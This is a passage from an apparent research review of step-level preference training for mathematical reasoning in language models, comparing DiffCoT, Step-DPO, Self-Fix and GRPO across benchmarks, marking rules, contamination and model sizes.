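| Qwen3-8B | Main results | 14.0 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 26.6 |
| | Full set | 12.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 23.2 |

On the full set, DiffCoT loses its small lead on Llama3-8B, and Step-DPO comes first. On the two Qwen models, DiffCoT still leads Full-Step-DPO by 7.0 and 6.2 points, about four standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. Eleven of the 12 scores are lower than on the smaller sample, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to be easier. Because this affected all the methods, the gaps between them changed less than many of the scores did. For the same reason, paired tests can detect smaller differences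 between methods.

Sampling error casts doubt on many individual gains of one or two points, in DiffCoT's results and elsewhere, but not on DiffCoT's overall lead on MATH with Qwen models. That lead depends much more on how the answers are marked.

### How the marking rule changes the result

Cao and colleagues marked the Qwen models' answers under three rules. The strict rule, which they use for their main results, requires the right number on a last line that begins with "Answer:". The format-free rule takes the last number in the output as the answer. The loosest rule accepts any output that contains the right answer.

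Each cell gives the untrained model's accuracy, then DiffCoT's. The bottom row, which Cao and colleagues don't report, is the average across levels, weighted by the number of test problems in each.

| MATH level | Qwen3-4B, strict | Qwen3-4B, format-free | Qwen3-4B, contains | Qwen3-8B, strict | Qwen3-8B, format-free | Qwen3-8B, contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 / 75.0 | 62.7 / 88.0 | 88.3 / 91.7 | 69.7 / 77.0 | 75.6 / 79.9 | 87.0 / 85.1 |
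| 2 | 35.0 / 48.7 | 38.9 / 77.0 | 75.6 / 87.7 | 51.1 / 58.1 | 58.0 / 74.3 | 81.3 / 78.4 |
| 3 | 21.6 / 33.1 | 26.2 / 73.8 | 71.7 / 86.3 | 31.3 / 42.8 | 37.0 / 71.5 | 77.8 / 79.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 / 24.4 | 11.6 / 62.9 | 59.6 / 78.3 | 14.0 / 26.6 | 16.4 / 43.9 | 62.4 / 70.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 / 13.2 | 6.8 / 37.3 | 48.0 / 61.9 | 4.9 / 14.9 | 6.9 / 49.0 | 51.2 / 65.7 |
| All | 19.9 / 32.2 | 23.0 / 63.3 | 64.6 / 78.6 | 27.0 / 37.2 | 31.2 / 60.1 | 68.4 / 73.7 |

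The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 3.9%, 6.8% or 48.0% on MATH Level 5, depending on the scoring rule. On Qwen3-8B, DiffCoT's advantage across all of MATH is 10.2 points under the strict rule, 28.9 under the format-free rule and 5.3 under the loosest rule.

Cao and colleagues conclude that DiffCoT clearly improves results under all three rules. On MATH, this holds for the first two rules but not for the loosest, under which DiffCoT scores below Step-DPO, Full-Step-DPO and the untrained model at Levels 1 and 2 on Qwen3-8B. Step-DPO also beats DiffCoT under the loosest rule on SVAMP with Qwen3-4B (94.7% against 92.2%) and, by half a point, on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B.

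None of the three rules measures exactly whether the model solved the problem. The strict rule rejects a correct answer in the wrong format. The format-free rule reads the last number in the solution, so it fails when another number follows the answer, and it may misread a fraction such as 3/4 as 4. It can also give a lower score than the strict rule. Full-Step-DPO with Qwen3-4B scored 18.4% at Level 4 under the strict rule and 17.6% under the format-free one. The loosest rule accepts any solution that contains the answer, so when the answer is 3, a wrong solution that includes the words "Step 3" is marked correct.

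The right number is less likely to appear by chance on AIME, where many answers have three digits. The untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the right number somewhere in 23.3% of its AIME solutions but ended on it in only 6.6%. So the model probably reaches some correct answers but fails to finish on them. It might keep writing, switch to another answer or reach its length limit.

Part of DiffCoT's gain therefore comes from how its solutions end. At Levels 1 to 3 on Qwen3-8B, the right answer appears about as often without DiffCoT as with it, but DiffCoT's solutions end with it more often, by 34.5 points at Level 3. At Levels 4 and 5, and at every level on Qwen3-4B, the right answer also appears more often with DiffCoT, which suggests that the model solves more problems. However, DiffCoT writes more text than the other methods, which gives it more chances to match if the loosest rule also searches the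 discarded versions of steps.

Finishing properly is useful, but it isn't the error correction that DiffCoT aims to teach. Cao and colleagues could separate the two by having a person or a strong model read a sample of the solutions that pass only the loosest rule and count how many reached the answer by valid reasoning.

### Why one model scores 27% and 73%

Before training, Qwen3-8B scores 27.0% on MATH in Cao and colleagues' setup and 72.9% in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*. This 46-point gap is more than four times the gain from DiffCoT and more than 50 times the gain from Self-Fix Step-DPO on this model.

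The developers' own scores are higher still. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives separate results for the model's two modes. In thinking mode, the default, the model reasons at length before replying, and in non-thinking mode it replies directly.

| Source | Test | Conditions | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MATH | Limited number of steps, strict format | 27.0 |
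| Cao and colleagues | MATH | The same, but the answer may appear anywhere | 68.4 |
| *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* | MATH | Most probable token at each point | 72.9 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | MATH-500 | Non-thinking mode | 87.4 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | MATH-500 | Thinking mode | 97.4 |

MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, but its standard error at these scores is less than two points, so the choice of problems can't explain much of the difference. The model isn't too weak for MATH either, since even its base version, before instruction tuning, scores 60.8% in the developers' tests.

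A cap on the number of steps probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Cao and colleagues allow three steps at Level 1 and six at Levels 4 and 5, but a hard competition problem can easily need more. A model can put several operations into one step, but that loses some of the benefit of writing the reasoning out. Their published prompt for a GSM8K-style problem requires exactly five steps, which is usually enough for GSM8K, and the untrained model scores 87.3% on that benchmark, fairly close to the 92.8% in the Self-Fix experiments.

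Dropping the strict format requirement raises the untrained model's score only from 27.0% to 31.2%, so the format explains little of the low score. The format-free rule can't parse every kind of answer, but DiffCoT passes it on about 60% of the same problems, so it can recognise the answers to most of them. The untrained model mostly ends on the wrong number, even though the right one appears in 68% of its outputs.

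Thinking mode would produce this pattern if the model reached the answer while thinking but hit a length limit before writing its reply. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that researchers have to turn thinking off explicitly, by changing a setting that inserts an empty thinking section before the reply. Qwen allowed up to 81,920 tokens per answer when it tested its 4-billion-parameter thinking models on hard tasks, far more than six ordinary steps would take.

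However, thinking mode can't fully explain this pattern, because Cao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter backbone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has no thinking mode and still shows it (19.9%, 23.0% and 64.6% under the three rules). An ordinary solution can also hit a length limit, or the prompt may suit both models poorly. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the step limit, the length limit and the prompt one at a time.

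The same discrepancy appears on AIME 2025. Cao and colleagues trained the Qwen models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, allowed six steps, and got these results under the strict rule and the loosest one:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, strict | Qwen3-4B, contains | Qwen3-8B, strict | Qwen3-8B, contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.5 | 23.3 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Step-DPO | 10.0 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 24.4 |
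| Full-Step-DPO | 12.2 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| DiffCoT | 30.0 | 35.5 | 20.0 | 26.6 |

On a 30-problem benchmark, each problem is worth 3.3 points. On Qwen3-4B, DiffCoT leads Full-Step-DPO by about five problems under the strict rule. Its other leads over the best rival, including both leads under the loosest rule, are all under two problems. Vals AI ran each model eight times on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 because the sets are small. Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but the score still depends on the same few problems.

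Llama3-8B and Ministral3-8B solved none of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, so Cao and colleagues had too few correct solutions to build training pairs for them. The hardest benchmarks are therefore not useful for training or testing the weakest models.

On AIME 2025, DiffCoT's 30.0% is a large improvement on the 5.5% in Cao and colleagues' setup, but it is well below the 47.4% that Qwen reports in its own setup for the same 4-billion-parameter model without further training. On MATH, Qwen3-8B with DiffCoT scores 37.2% under the strict rule, about half of what the model scores without further training in the Self-Fix experiments.

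DiffCoT may therefore be recovering some of the ability that the step limit or the prompt suppresses. This would also help explain why it improves Llama3-8B so little. Llama3-8B has a weighted MATH score of 14.3% before training, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 20.5% for the model's base version, so the setup seems to lower its score much less than it lowers the Qwen models' scores. Cao and colleagues' explanation, that stronger models make better use of the training data, also fits these results.

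Cao and colleagues compared all the methods under the same restrictions, so DiffCoT's lead is real within that setup. It is unknown whether the lead would remain without those restrictions.

Scores often differ widely between setups, as Rao and colleagues' low starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed. Professional testers also get different results. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* reports 99.4% for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting, while Vals AI reports 96.0% for GPT-5 on the same 500 problems, a difference of 17 correct answers. A gain is meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same setup, and if that baseline is far below the model developers' own score, the setup may be faulty.

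### Problems the model may have seen before

Benchmark problems and their solutions are on the web, so they can end up in a model's pretraining data. A model can then give the right answer from memory. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found AIME 2024 significantly contaminated for most leading models and judged it unsuitable for measuring their ability.

A drop in accuracy on newer problems doesn't prove that a model memorised the older ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), one model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the model reaching a conclusion less often, on 36.7% of the 2025 problems compared with 62.0% of the earlier ones. When it reached one, it was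 right on every 2025 problem and 90.3% of the earlier ones.

The paper reports signs of partial memorisation in the solutions that never reached a conclusion. On the older problems, 6.6% of these solutions still contained the right answer, while none did on the 2025 set. But only 19 of the 2025 problems had such solutions, and even at a rate of 6.6% there would be about a 27% chance that none of the 19 contained the right answer. Even if all these right answers came from memory, they would account for only 2.5 of the 58.5 points.

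Keeping test problems secret prevents leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues found that it had little effect on how quickly a benchmark saturates. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. *MathArena* uses new public competitions instead, because outsiders can't check results on private problems. Cao and colleagues only partly follow this approach by testing on AIME 2025. Their training problems come from earlier years, but Qwen released both backbones after the exam took place in February 2025, so the exam problems could have been in the pretraining data.

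Contamination affects the comparison of training methods less than it affects the scores. All the methods start from the same backbone, so any answers it has memorised raise the baseline and the trained models' scores alike. Contamination could still distort the measured gains through the preference pairs, which come mostly from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Those sets are also public. If the backbone has memorised a solution to one of their problems, that solution passes the answer check and becomes a chosen text. Training then rewards the model for reproducing memorised solutions, which may help on test problems it has also seen but not on new ones.

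Altered problems can help detect memorised answers. GSM-Symbolic, for example, uses templates to vary GSM8K problems. In the button problem, Mark could start with 18 buttons and get five times as many from Shane, so he would have 108 before Sam takes half, and the answer would be 54. A model that remembers the original answer, 28, would get this wrong, but one that can do the steps would find it no harder than before. GSM-Plus alters each GSM8K problem in several ways, including rewording it and changing what it asks for. MATH-Perturb alters hard MATH problems, in some cases so that the original method no longer works.

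Models lose accuracy when the numbers in a problem change, as Kodavali and Singh (2026) note in *LANTERN*'s summary of the GSM-Symbolic results. Memorisation is one possible cause, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Using numbers of similar size makes the test fairer, and keeping the original solution method helps to separate recall of an answer from recall of a procedure.

Researchers could test preference training by comparing its gains on the original and altered problems. A method that adds three points on both GSM8K and the altered version has probably taught something general, while a gain that appears only on GSM8K is specific to familiar problems. Neither Cao and colleagues nor the Self-Fix researchers report such a comparison. SVAMP comes closest because its creators built it by varying existing word problems, but Cao and colleagues also sampled training problems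 from it, so a model can learn its typical variations before the test.

GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses test transfer to other exams, but a model could score higher on them either because it has learned to reason more soundly or because its training data included their problems too.

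## Do the accuracy gains hold on other, larger and newer models?

Step-DPO gives the best evidence on whether accuracy gains carry over to other models, because several later papers ran it as a baseline. Lai and colleagues originally tested it on eight backbones with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues ran it on four backbones for Full-Step-DPO, Cao and colleagues on four for DiffCoT, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* on seven. *MDPO* (2025) adds one more run. All four later papers propose a competing method, so their researchers had less reason to tune Step-DPO carefully.

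The table gives the change in accuracy after Step-DPO, in percentage points. For Cao and colleagues' runs, the MATH figure is an average across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of test problems in each. Dashes mark missing results.

| Experiment | Backbone | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-RL | 7B | +1.5 | +0.5 | – | – |
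| | DeepSeekMath-SFT | 7B | +1.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 7B | +1.0 | +0.3 | – | – |
| | Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 32B | +2.0 | +0.9 | – | – |
| | Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 57B | +1.9 | +0.2 | – | – |
| | Llama-3-70B-SFT | 70B | +2.6 | +1.1 | – | – |
| | Qwen2-72B-SFT | 72B | +3.0 | +1.0 | – | – |
| | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 72B | +1.4 | +1.6 | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 7B | +0.7 | +1.9 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
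| | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 8B | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| | DeepSeekMath-SFT | 7B | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 7B | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| *MDPO* | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7B | +0.9 | – | – | – |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 8B | +0.7 | +0.5 | – | – |
| | Qwen3-4B | 4B | +1.5 | +2.8 | – | – |
| | Qwen3-8B | 8B | +0.9 | −0.9 | – | – |
| | Ministral3-8B | 8B | +5.0 | +4.8 | – | – |
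| Self-Fix researchers | DeepSeekMath-SFT | 7B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +5.2 | −1.1 |
| | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 7B | +1.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7B | +1.4 | +1.2 | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7B | +1.0 | +0.6 | +9.6 | +7.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 8B | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +1.4 | +0.2 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14B | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

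Accuracy on MATH rose in 15 of the 16 later runs, usually by about one point, which agrees with the gains of 1.0 to 1.5 points that Lai and colleagues reported for their 7-billion-parameter backbones. On GSM8K, accuracy rose in 11 of 15 runs and fell in two. Across the Self-Fix researchers' seven backbones, the average gain was 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Many of these changes are individually within the noise, but 15 rises in 16 runs would be very unlikely if Step-DPO had no effect, even though some runs share a backbone or training pairs.

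The later papers do not confirm the gains of two to three points on models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, because their largest backbone has 14 billion parameters. That backbone gained 0.5 points on MATH.

Results are less consistent on GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses, which differ more from the training problems. Of the 22 changes in the table, ten are gains, nine are losses and three are zero. Most of the losses are one to four questions, but MetaMath-Mistral-7B answered ten fewer of the 272 OCWCourses questions correctly. DeepSeekMath-SFT's loss on that set appears in two papers with identical scores, so it may be a single measurement. The largest gain, 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GaoKao2023, is also doubtful. The same model gained only 1.0 point on MATH, so the marking program may have failed to read some of its answers before training.

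Lai and colleagues' largest models mostly improved on unfamiliar competition problems. On Odyssey-MATH, Qwen2-72B-SFT rose from 44.2% to 47.0% and Qwen2-72B-Instruct from 47.0% to 50.1%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2-72B-SFT rose from one correct answer to three, while Qwen2-72B-Instruct fell from five to four.

### Why the same backbone can gain different amounts

Three of the papers test DeepSeekMath-SFT and Qwen2-7B-SFT, which helps to separate the possible causes. Xu and colleagues downloaded the versions that Lai and colleagues had already trained, so only the testing differed. Both models scored about a point lower on MATH than in the original paper, before and after Step-DPO, but the gains were exactly the same.

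The Self-Fix researchers repeated the training of both backbones on the same 10,000 pairs. The gain on MATH nearly disappeared for DeepSeekMath-SFT, falling from 1.2 points to 0.1, but rose from 1.0 to 1.4 for Qwen2-7B-SFT. Differences in testing probably don't explain this, because the starting scores match Xu and colleagues' exactly. But the Self-Fix researchers made three passes over the data in batches of 4 pairs, while Lai and colleagues made eight passes in batches of 128.

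Most of the backbones in these two later papers were also trained on another model's mistakes and corrections. Lai and colleagues' test suggests that this reduces the gains, since Qwen2-7B-SFT gained only 0.3 points when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Llama-3-8B-SFT, the only backbone to lose accuracy on MATH, was trained on these ready-made pairs. However, the same pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.4 points, so the origin of the text can't fully explain the results.

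Cao and colleagues made more changes. They trained for one pass on a few hundred problems per dataset, using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They set β to 0.1, where Lai and colleagues had used 0.4 or 0.5. Their prompt also fixed the number of steps, which contributed to very low starting scores. Ministral3-8B made the largest gain on MATH in the table, but it started at about 17% and lost 3.5 points on SVAMP, so its gain is weak evidence of how Step-DPO would perform under ordinary conditions.

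### Do larger models gain more?

In Lai and colleagues' results, gains on MATH tend to grow with model size. Their nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between three Qwen2 models that had supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Step-DPO added 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.9 at 57 billion and 3.0 at 72 billion. These gains equal 2%, 4% and 8% of the problems each model had been getting wrong, and the largest model had the fewest wrong to begin with.

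But the models differed in more than size. The 57-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only 14 billion of its parameters for each token. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained for eight passes over the pairs and the larger ones for four, and β was higher for the 72-billion-parameter models. Lai and colleagues also describe a single set of 10,000 pairs, which can't be each model's own output. If a large model generated them, some of the trend may come from the text being more familiar to the large models.

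Increasing the preference pairs from 5,000 to 10,000 left Qwen2-7B-SFT at 55.8% on MATH but raised Qwen2-72B-SFT from 64.1% to 64.7%. The larger model may have learned more from the extra pairs, or those pairs may have suited it better.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct's small gain suggests that earlier preference training matters as well. The model gained about as much on MATH as DeepSeekMath-RL, which is a tenth of its size and had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

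The later runs show no clear trend in accuracy gains between 4 and 14 billion parameters. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B gained more than Qwen3-8B from both Step-DPO and DiffCoT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the Qwen3-4B model used is a separately trained version without a thinking mode.

Few studies compare sizes within one family under the same conditions. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes with identical settings. After DPO, accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions was 31.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 16.5% at 3 billion, 43.5% at 7 billion and 74.0% at 14 billion. They give no scores from before training, so the gains are unknown. The 7-billion-parameter model normally scores about 90%, which suggests that the training or the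 test setup severely lowered its score. They attribute the dip at 3 billion to the shared settings, since identical settings favour whichever sizes they happen to suit.

*Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found a larger improvement at 14 billion than at 3 billion. Its training method starts with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter model rewrites those it rates as too terse or too elaborate for the small model to follow, and the small model then learns to imitate the results.

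The next stage, CogPO, is a form of DPO that varies β with the kind of pair. If both solutions are correct but only one suits the small model, β is 0.1. If the rejected solution is wrong, β is 0.5 when the chosen one suits the model and 0.2 when it doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues compared CogPO with plain DPO and with SimPO, a version without a reference model. All three started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same pairs:

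| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 73.6 | 89.5 | 40.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 20.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 43.6 |
| SFT after rewriting | 26.7 | 84.0 | 91.9 | 45.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 23.3 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 45.7 |
| The same, then SimPO | 26.7 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 46.0 |
| The same, then CogPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 46.6 |

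SFT accounts for 10.4 of the 10.8 points gained on MATH-500. CogPO adds two more correct answers there and one on AIME, while plain DPO slightly lowers both scores. Cai and colleagues measured the effect of model size for the whole procedure, so their result probably reflects imitation more than preference pairs. They also explain it in terms of imitation, saying that the solutions are hard for the 3-billion-parameter model to learn because of the gap in ability between it and its teacher.

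### Do newer backbones leave less to gain?

Self-Fix Step-DPO, which adds correction training to Step-DPO, helped less on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The Self-Fix researchers suggest that these recent models already correct themselves more often, so there is less new behaviour to teach. Their figures allow a rough test of this idea. Step-DPO doesn't teach correction, so only the gain from the second stage should shrink as the self-correction rate rises. The last two columns give changes on MATH in percentage points:

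| Backbone | Self-correction rate before training (%) | Step-DPO | Added by correction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 5.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 8.0 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-SFT | 8.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.0 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

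The pattern holds on MATH, where correction training helped the three models with the lowest self-correction rates and had almost no effect on the others or made them worse. Step-DPO's gains show no clear relation to the rate. The pattern disappears on GSM8K, where correction training added 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three recent models and an average of 0.4 on the rest. The unclear definition of the self-correction rate also weakens this test.

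Gains may also be small because a high starting score leaves fewer mistakes to fix, although Step-DPO still added a full point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had the highest starting score on MATH (83.6%). The age of the training pairs may matter more. They contain mistakes by models from 2024 or earlier, and training a newer model to avoid those mistakes has little effect if it seldom makes them.

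DiffCoT, by contrast, helped newer models more. Averaged over the whole of MATH, it added 12.3 points on Qwen3-4B, 10.2 on Qwen3-8B and 7.3 on Ministral3-8B, but only 1.1 on Llama3-8B, the oldest of the four. Llama3-8B should have gained the most if newer models had little room to improve.

The step limit in Cao and colleagues' setup probably lowers Qwen3-8B's starting score, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the Self-Fix explanation than it appears. A fixed number of steps also leaves the model little room to notice and correct mistakes. If DiffCoT's gains come partly from restoring that ability, both findings could be right. Running DiffCoT on Qwen3-8B without the step limit would test this.

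A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. In Cao and colleagues' setup, Step-DPO added only 0.9 points to Qwen3-8B's score, when the model was getting almost three quarters of the problems wrong. So the small gain on this model probably isn't due to a shortage of mistakes to fix.

### Preference pairs or reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the usual way to train strong reasoning models. One common form is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, and an automatic check gives each one a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets an advantage:

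$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight solutions to the button problem reach the correct answer, 28. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solutions get an advantage of about 1.73 and the incorrect ones about −0.58. The updated model then writes the next group of solutions.

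GRPO therefore needs no pairs, and the model keeps learning from its current mistakes. It still shares some weaknesses with whole-solution DPO. When only the final answer is rewarded, every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so false steps become more likely if the solution happens to reach the right answer. The model also learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since all the advantages are zero.

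Fresh samples seem to matter more than whether the method compares pairs or groups of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO trailed GRPO, but online DPO, which refreshes the pairs during training, matched GRPO. With online DPO, however, the model's responses became very short unless the researchers also kept updating the reference model.

For smaller models, the best evidence comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*. Their method trains a verifier to score each step and treats the sharpest change in score as the likely first error. The model checks that point with rollouts, and the corrected labels improve the verifier, whose scores then select the preference pairs. The loss combines imitation of the chosen solution with a preference term and needs no reference model. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MBPP, a set of programming problems:

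| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.2 / 29.3 | 22.1 / 24.0 | 39.1 / 29.6 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 37.8 / 30.4 | 26.3 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 29.1 |
| The same, then DPO | 8.3 / 16.3 | 23.9 / 26.0 | 41.0 / 18.0 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 41.6 / 36.6 | 29.3 / 28.5 | 45.4 / 34.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.2 / 35.2 | 26.5 / 25.6 | 44.7 / 33.4 |
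| SAPO, third round | 41.6 / 36.7 | 34.2 / 28.9 | 49.7 / 35.4 |

GRPO scores highest only on GSM8K with Qwen. Even Pang and colleagues' 2024 loss, which adds an imitation term to DPO, beats it in the other five comparisons. Plain DPO lowers every score, sometimes severely, so these small models seem to need the imitation term.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO depends on a capable backbone, and a simple calculation supports this. Before training, the Llama model solves 5.3% of GSM8K problems. If every problem were equally hard, only about 35% of groups of eight solutions would contain a right answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. After SFT, the model solves 22.1% of problems, and the share of groups with a right answer would rise to about 86%.

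GRPO did better on MATH, which was not used in training. With Qwen, it scored 34.5%, compared with 31.7% for SAPO and 22.7% for DPO with the imitation term. With Gemma, GRPO and SAPO both scored about 24%, while DPO with the imitation term scored 12.0%, nine points below SFT. Some of the preference methods' advantage on GSM8K may therefore be specific to problems like those in the training set.

Mohammadi and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, but their results don't establish which is better. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO scored 72.0% and DPO 43.5%. At 14 billion the gap was only three questions out of 200, and at 1.5 billion DPO was ahead. The two methods used different training data. GRPO also rewarded the required answer format, which the models were first trained to use on about 80 examples, so part of its lead could come from following that format.

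Self-Fix tests what it calls standard RL in place of Step-DPO as the first stage. With this change, final accuracy on MATH fell from 55.6% to 53.3% for Qwen2-7B-SFT and from 58.6% to 55.7% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. However, the paper doesn't name the algorithm in that comparison and describes Step-DPO itself as reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence about GRPO.

The main practical advantage of offline preference training is that it takes less compute. Researchers can generate the pairs once and reuse them, as most of the Step-DPO runs did. Cao and colleagues needed about 11 GPU-hours for training and inference on 300 GSM8K problems. Kadlčík and Štefánik's online runs took weeks, but reinforcement learning on a small model can be faster. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run of 11 hours and 16 minutes for its variant of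 GRPO, nearly the same as for plain GRPO. The variant scored 6.0 points higher than plain GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.6.

Preference optimisation can also follow reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-RL, trained with GRPO, scores 51.7% on MATH, compared with 46.8% for the instruction-tuned version. Step-DPO then raised the score to 53.2%, a much smaller gain than GRPO's, but it required only a fixed set of preference pairs.

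Pairs are also useful where no program can check the answer, because a person or a reward model can still rank two responses. On such open-ended tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues again found that online DPO did slightly better than GRPO. Training on mathematics alone helped little on those tasks and sometimes made the model worse at them.

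## Does recovery from a wrong step depend on the kind of error and the size of the model?

How well a model seems to recover from a wrong step depends partly on how researchers score its continuations.

Suppose a model receives partial solutions to four problems, with a mistake in each solution, and continues each one eight times. It reaches the right answer 8, 6, 5 and 1 times, or 20 out of 32 in total. When it continues the same partial solutions without the mistakes, it reaches the right answer 30 out of 32 times.

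| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Correction success rate | Accuracy after the corrupted prefix | 20/32 = 62.5% |
| Robustness ratio | Accuracy after the corrupted prefix divided by accuracy after the clean one | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Majority robustness | Share of problems with at least five of eight continuations correct | 3/4 = 75% |

Majority robustness can understate a moderate loss. If a model's chance of success on every problem fell from 95% to 80%, its majority robustness would fall only from nearly 100% to 94%. The robustness ratio has a different weakness, because a model that ignored its prefix completely would score 1.

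Error localisation is a separate test in which the model is given a finished solution and must identify the first wrong step, such as "42 + 14 = 54" in the button problem, but doesn't have to fix it.

### Five changes to a partial solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the opening steps of correct GSM8K solutions and changed them in five ways, using 100 problems for each change:

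- An arithmetic error gives one equation a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- A changed unit turns 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds.
- A false expert claim follows a correct equation, for example "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4".
- Skipped steps leave the solution unfinished, followed by "Therefore, the answer is:".
- Extra text adds irrelevant remarks between correct steps.

The table gives averages over the 13 models. The slope is the rise in the robustness ratio for each tenfold increase in model size.

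| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96.4 | 78.4 | 18.0 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 0.065 |
| False expert claim | 96.4 | 93.5 | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | 95.2 | 93.0 | 2.2 | 0.031 |
| Extra text | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 0.006 |

Only the arithmetic error replaces a true value with a false one, so it is the only clear test of correction. The false claim leaves the correct equation in place, and in the published example of extra text, the padded solution contains the final answer. Small losses on these two changes show that models can pick out a correct number from misleading or irrelevant text, which is easier than repairing a wrong one.

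A false claim can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use the claim. In one problem, someone did 30 squats yesterday and adds five each day. Given a statement that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B didn't use the false sum, but it treated the daily increase as growing and answered 60 instead of 45.

The measured loss from changed units is probably too high, because many questions don't specify a unit for the answer. When the question is only how long a job takes, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes. The test can also reward a mistaken correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly labelled 10,800 seconds an incorrect value for three hours, then returned to minutes and got the expected answer.

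The eight open models have published sizes. Their changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Arithmetic error | Changed unit | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
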